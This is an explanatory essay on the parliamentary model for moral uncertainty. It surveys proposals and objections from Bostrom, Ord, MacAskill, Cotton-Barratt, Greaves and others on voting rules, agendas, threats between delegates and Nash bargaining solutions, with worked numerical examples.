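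MacAskill divided the cases much as Ord had. When we can compare theories, we can use expected utility theory and don't need a parliament. For example, he suggested that killing one person to save someone slightly less happy is wrong on both utilitarianism and a rights-based view, but you might think it much more wrong on the second. In other cases he had no idea how to compare theories, such as whether adding a person whose life isn't worth living is worse according to total or average utilitarianism. For those cases he thought something like the parliamentary model was right, but called it "more of a suggestion than a concrete proposal". The 2014 group project also called the model "under-specified".

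In his preferred version, MacAskill would rescale the incomparable theories so that their scores have equal variance and then maximise expected value, without using delegates. He credited this method to Owen Cotton-Barratt. If you applied it to Wei Dai's two projects, each view would have the same gap between its better and worse option, and B would win by 99 to 1, as it does in the parliament. If you kept the original scales, A would win by 2 × 10^43. The winner therefore depends on which cases you count as comparable, and MacAskill gave examples in his comment but no test for deciding this.

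Bostrom returned to the model in a later talk at Oxford, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, which discussed arguments that would overturn your view of where to direct your efforts. The slides go through ten arguments about whether to vote in a national election, each reversing the conclusion of the one before. One partial remedy he suggested for someone in this position was to take moral uncertainty into account. He said that "something like the Parliamentary Model" looked "fairly robust", meaning that it was unlikely to have a totally crazy implication. He also suggested that someone who is partly an egoist and partly an altruist, and whose altruistic reasoning keeps changing direction, might go with the egoistic part until the altruistic reasoning settles down.

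He still called the parliament a metaphor and said it might not be exactly the right way to think about the problem. He described the delegates discussing and compromising until they work out what to do, and did not mention the pretended chances.

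## What the proposal left undefined: the voting rule, the agenda and threats

In a comment under the post, Bostrom wrote that voting systems have known problems and that he and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda. They also wanted to stop the delegates from blackmailing each other, but hadn't fully specified what that ruled out. He called the result "far from a complete formal model". *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quoted the comment in 2014, and participants in that thread tried to complete the model in the style of the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians work on a problem together through many small public comments. The participants didn't settle on a model, but several of their examples show where the gaps matter.

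### The voting rule

In 2009 a LessWrong commenter argued that the missing voting rule was fatal. Some rules always give the decision to the largest group, while others share decisions out in proportion to votes. To choose between them, you have to know how much say a minority view should have. The parliament was supposed to settle that question, so anyone who could choose the rule wouldn't need the parliament.

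Someone replied that axiomatic approaches to decision theory don't seem to require you to know beforehand which outcomes you want, and that the parliament was more an aid to intuition than a solution. Thinking it through might lead you back to ordinary expected utility, but could still help you understand what the utility function should look like.

The 2021 report by Newberry and Ord lends some support to both sides. They treat the moral parliament as a family of methods and tentatively prefer Bostrom's pretended chances, because no majority can then dictate and even a small group is worth bargaining with. These are reasons about how influence should be distributed, which the objector had said you would need to settle first. They also show that rival methods amount to parliaments with other rules:

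| Method | Equivalent parliament |
|---|---|
| Follow your favourite theory | The party with the most delegates decides everything |
| Choose the option most likely to be permissible | Approval voting, with no deals or tactical voting |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Delegates score every option and the highest total wins, with no deals or tactical voting |

Under the method in the middle row, Kira would order the linguine, which 50 of the 100 delegates consider permissible. Newberry and Ord concede that these equivalences might make the parliament seem to add little, but they think the translation makes the methods easier to compare and lets philosophers apply results from political theory.

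They also argue that some versions of the parliament can reach compromises that no version of maximising expected choiceworthiness can. Suppose option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 5 on both. However you weight the theories, either A or B has a weighted score of at least 5.5, so the compromise never wins. But the compromise wouldn't win under Newberry and Ord's preferred rule either, if the delegates care about expected scores. In an evenly split parliament, each side expects 5.5 from voting for its favourite, and with any other split the larger side expects more.

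The argument works better if the compromise scores 6 on both theories. With 60 delegates for the first theory and 40 for the second, the expected scores without a deal are 6.4 for the first side and 4.6 for the second. If 20 of the 60 vote for A and everyone else votes for the compromise, these rise to 6.8 and 5. Both sides would accept this deal without converting between the theories' scales, and the compromise would win by 80 to 20. Maximising expected choiceworthiness selects the compromise only if the first theory's weight, after any conversion between the scales, is between about 44% and 56%.

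### The agenda

The result also depends on which questions come to a vote, and a participant in the 2014 thread described a case with only one. If, say, 51 delegates think option A slightly better than option B and 49 think it vastly worse, A wins, because the 49 have nothing to offer in exchange. The parliament then ignores the stakes, which is also an objection to following your favourite theory. The participant found this "pretty terrible" and didn't think the case could be dismissed as artificial, since someone might have to make a single important decision on their deathbed.

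The participant preferred to take account of how strongly the delegates feel. That works only if you can compare strength of feeling across theories, or at least measure it against how much other issues matter under the same theory. Someone else suggested dummy motions, which the delegates believe are real but you never carry out, so that the 49 have something to concede. They admitted that this was ugly. It would also make the verdict depend on which dummy motions you invented, because the 51 will give up A only for something they want more.

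A more promising suggestion was for the delegates to bargain before they know which decisions you will face, and to agree on a policy for all of them. The 51 could then accept B here in return for getting their way when they have more at stake. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the model needed something like this, citing the voting cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each decision is between only two of these options, the delegates have no compromise to offer within it, so bargaining over that decision alone cannot break the cycle. He, Ord and MacAskill had proved that similar methods produce such cycles if you apply them only once you know which options are available.

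Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect, and it leaves them with a dilemma about how much the delegates should decide at once. If the delegates vote on each decision separately, they can choose a series of decisions that is worse, by every theory's standards, than another they could have chosen. Suppose three theories have equal credence and there are three motions. Each motion is worth 1 to two of the theories and −3 to the third, and a different theory loses each time. Every motion passes by two to one, and every theory ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. All the delegates would have preferred to reject all three motions, and would have agreed to do so if they had bargained over them together.

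The same thing can happen between one bundle of decisions and the next, so the problem disappears entirely only if the delegates decide everything in your life in one vote. Newberry and Ord call that decision "intractably complex". They recommend using common sense and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are non-trivial and the options fairly well defined. This is reasonable advice, but they recognise that it leaves the defect in place. They think avoiding fanaticism almost requires some such defect. The philosopher Nick Beckstead has argued that every approach to uncertainty is reckless, timid or intransitive. A reckless approach lets tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate decisions, a timid one rules out trading a tiny loss of probability for any gain, however large, and an intransitive one can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The parliament is intransitive but not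 reckless.

Voting on a bundle of motions is difficult when a delegate's vote on one depends on the result of another. Suppose one motion declares that cows are people and the next forbids eating people. A delegate who objects to eating humans but not cows will want to know the result of the first vote before deciding on the second. One participant in the 2014 thread therefore wanted delegates to rank whole packages of results, but ten yes-or-no motions produce 1,024 possible packages. Another pointed out that if delegates vote on the motions in a fixed order, some will have a reason to bargain over the order too.

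A motion could also change the parliament's membership. People at two workshops in Boston had considered an AI that was designing its successor and whose own values came from a vote among several value systems. A majority could vote to leave the minority's values out of the successor, and the participants found no voting rule that reliably prevented this. One reply was that the delegates could promise never to support such a motion, though some might refuse if they expected a chance to shut their opponents out first.

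### Threats

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, commented under Bostrom's post that the main difficulty was to keep the delegates from negotiating like real agents, who might threaten to adopt extremely bad policies to gain leverage. He wondered whether any form of negotiation would match the right answer or only approximate it awkwardly.

Threats are more effective when delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Suppose 90 delegates favour option M and 10 favour option F. The 90 value M at 100, F at 80, and a third option, X, which they regard as a disaster, at −900. If everyone votes for their favourite, the 90 expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98. Now the 10 threaten to vote for X unless the parliament adopts F. The 90 think X would then have a 10% chance of winning, so they expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0 if they refuse. They accept F instead,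 which is worth 80 to them. In fact X would have lost by 90 votes to 10, and delegates who knew that the option with the most votes wins could have ignored the threat.

Bostrom wanted to forbid this kind of blackmail, but the ban is hard to define. In the split-vote case, 24 delegates sincerely favour an option that the other 76 think is terrible, and it seems legitimate for the 76 to offer them something to change their votes. The blackmailers cast the same kind of vote and receive the same kind of concession, but they would not have voted for X if there had been nobody to bargain with. A ban therefore has to refer to how the delegates would have voted without bargaining.

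A commenter in the 2014 thread proposed removing the delegates' intelligence instead, partly out of concern about what they might come up with if a superintelligent AI ran the model. Each delegate would follow a fixed rule for accepting deals. The commenter suggested that one could go further and replace the negotiation with a formula only inspired by parliaments.

### Bargaining without a parliament

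Bargaining theory supplies such a formula. You first specify the disagreement point, which is the outcome if no deal is reached. Cotton-Barratt suggested a lottery in which each theory's favourite option has a chance equal to your credence in that theory. Threats then achieve nothing, because refusing a deal always leads to the same lottery.

The Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, one deal gains each side 4 and another gains them 2 and 6. The Nash solution is the first deal, since 4 × 4 = 16 and 2 × 6 = 12. This method needs no exchange rate between theories, because multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten makes every product ten times as large, so the same deal still has the largest product.

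Cotton-Barratt used an example to test whether this was just another way of rescaling the theories' scores and adding them up. In the example, you will have to choose either between A and B or between C and D, with a 50% chance of each, and the theories bargain before you find out which.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory I | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory II | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The theories are mirror images, so any structural normalisation, meaning one based only on the pattern of scores, must treat them alike. Cotton-Barratt worked out the case where credence in Theory I is two-thirds and the normalised scores of C and D are tied. The contrast is clearer at a credence of 0.7, where A beats B by 1.4 to 0.3 and C beats D by 0.7 to 0.6, so A and C win under every structural normalisation.

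Without a deal, the expected payoff is 1.05 for Theory I and 0.45 for Theory II. Always choosing A and C would give them 1.5 and 0, so Theory II would refuse. Always choosing A and D would give them 1 each, which is slightly less than Theory I gets without a deal, so Theory I would refuse. The Nash solution lies between these policies. It always chooses A over B, and chooses C over D with probability y. Compared with no deal, Theory I then gains y/2 − 0.05 and Theory II gains 0.55 − y. The product of these gains is largest when y is 0.325.

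This calculation counts each theory's gain once. Cotton-Barratt later noted that if you multiply the gains of all the delegates, the theory with more delegates counts for more. Weighting the gains this way, by raising them to the powers 0.7 and 0.3, gives a y of about 0.415. D is more likely than C in both versions, so if you have to pick one outright, the bargain favours D, whereas every structural normalisation favours C.

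Greaves and Cotton-Barratt develop the weighted version. They consider three disagreement points: the lottery, a point that gives each theory its worst available score, and doing nothing. They think there is no fact about what would happen without a deal, because the bargaining is only a metaphor. They propose choosing whichever point leads to satisfactory verdicts, which is open to the objection the LessWrong commenter made about the voting rule.

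The choice of disagreement point affects how well the method resists fanaticism. Suppose you have 99% credence in a theory that scores one act 1 and another act 0, and 1% credence in a theory that scores them the other way round. If the disagreement point scores 0 on the 1% theory and anything below −99 on the 99% theory, the Nash solution is the act the 1% theory favors. Disagreement is so bad on the 99% theory that the bargain goes entirely against it, as if under a threat. Cotton-Barratt's lottery prevents this because it guarantees the 99% theory at least the expected score from a 99% chance of its favored act.

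Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also find that the method does not easily explain why people like to split donations between causes. James has a fixed budget and is unsure whether money does more good when spent on poverty or on animal welfare. If the value of spending on each cause is proportional to the amount spent, he maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to one cause, unless the two are exactly tied. Under the Nash solution, he can split the money in proportion to his credences. But giving the whole budget to one cause, chosen by a lottery with the same proportions, satisfies the Nash solution equally well, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with that.

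The problem of the agenda also returns. In their example, Jenny can either kill one person or let two die, and can give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality:

| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
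| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as a single decision, the Nash solution is to let two die and fund work on extinction risk. If she treats it as two decisions, the solution is to toss a coin for each, which gives her a one in four chance of killing someone and supporting the homeless, an outcome both theories score at −9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Any choice of scale seems arbitrary to them except a plan that covers everything, which is impractical.

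In their 2019 preprint, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to maximising expected choiceworthiness with a structural normalisation. In the version published in 2024, they say that both methods do much of what people had hoped for from the parliament, and that it seems an open question which is better.

Kaczmarek and colleagues are more optimistic. They replace the parliament with a market in which each theory owns a share of your resources equal to your credence in it. If the theories reach no agreement, each spends its share as it likes. This is the disagreement point, and it means that someone torn between two charities splits the money unless both theories prefer another arrangement. In one of their examples, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Utilitarianism would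 spend its half on fertility treatment and anti-natalism would spend its half on contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Each theory scores this split at 0 and spending everything on malaria nets at 3, so they agree to buy the nets.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the problem of small worlds with what they call decisionism, the principle that your options are the plans you can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should consider them together, but hardly anyone can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life. This is the most definite rule for the agenda that anyone has proposed for these models, and it gives a sensible answer in Jenny's case. But it also makes the right act depend on how well you can plan, so two people with the same credences and the same choices could get different verdicts because one of them can think further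 ahead. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on a plan, and say they are "cautiously optimistic" that something like decisionism will work.

The market does not help the person on their deathbed, who has only one decision to make, with two options. The theories have nothing to trade, so the result is either a lottery with a 51% chance of A or, if you want a definite answer, A.
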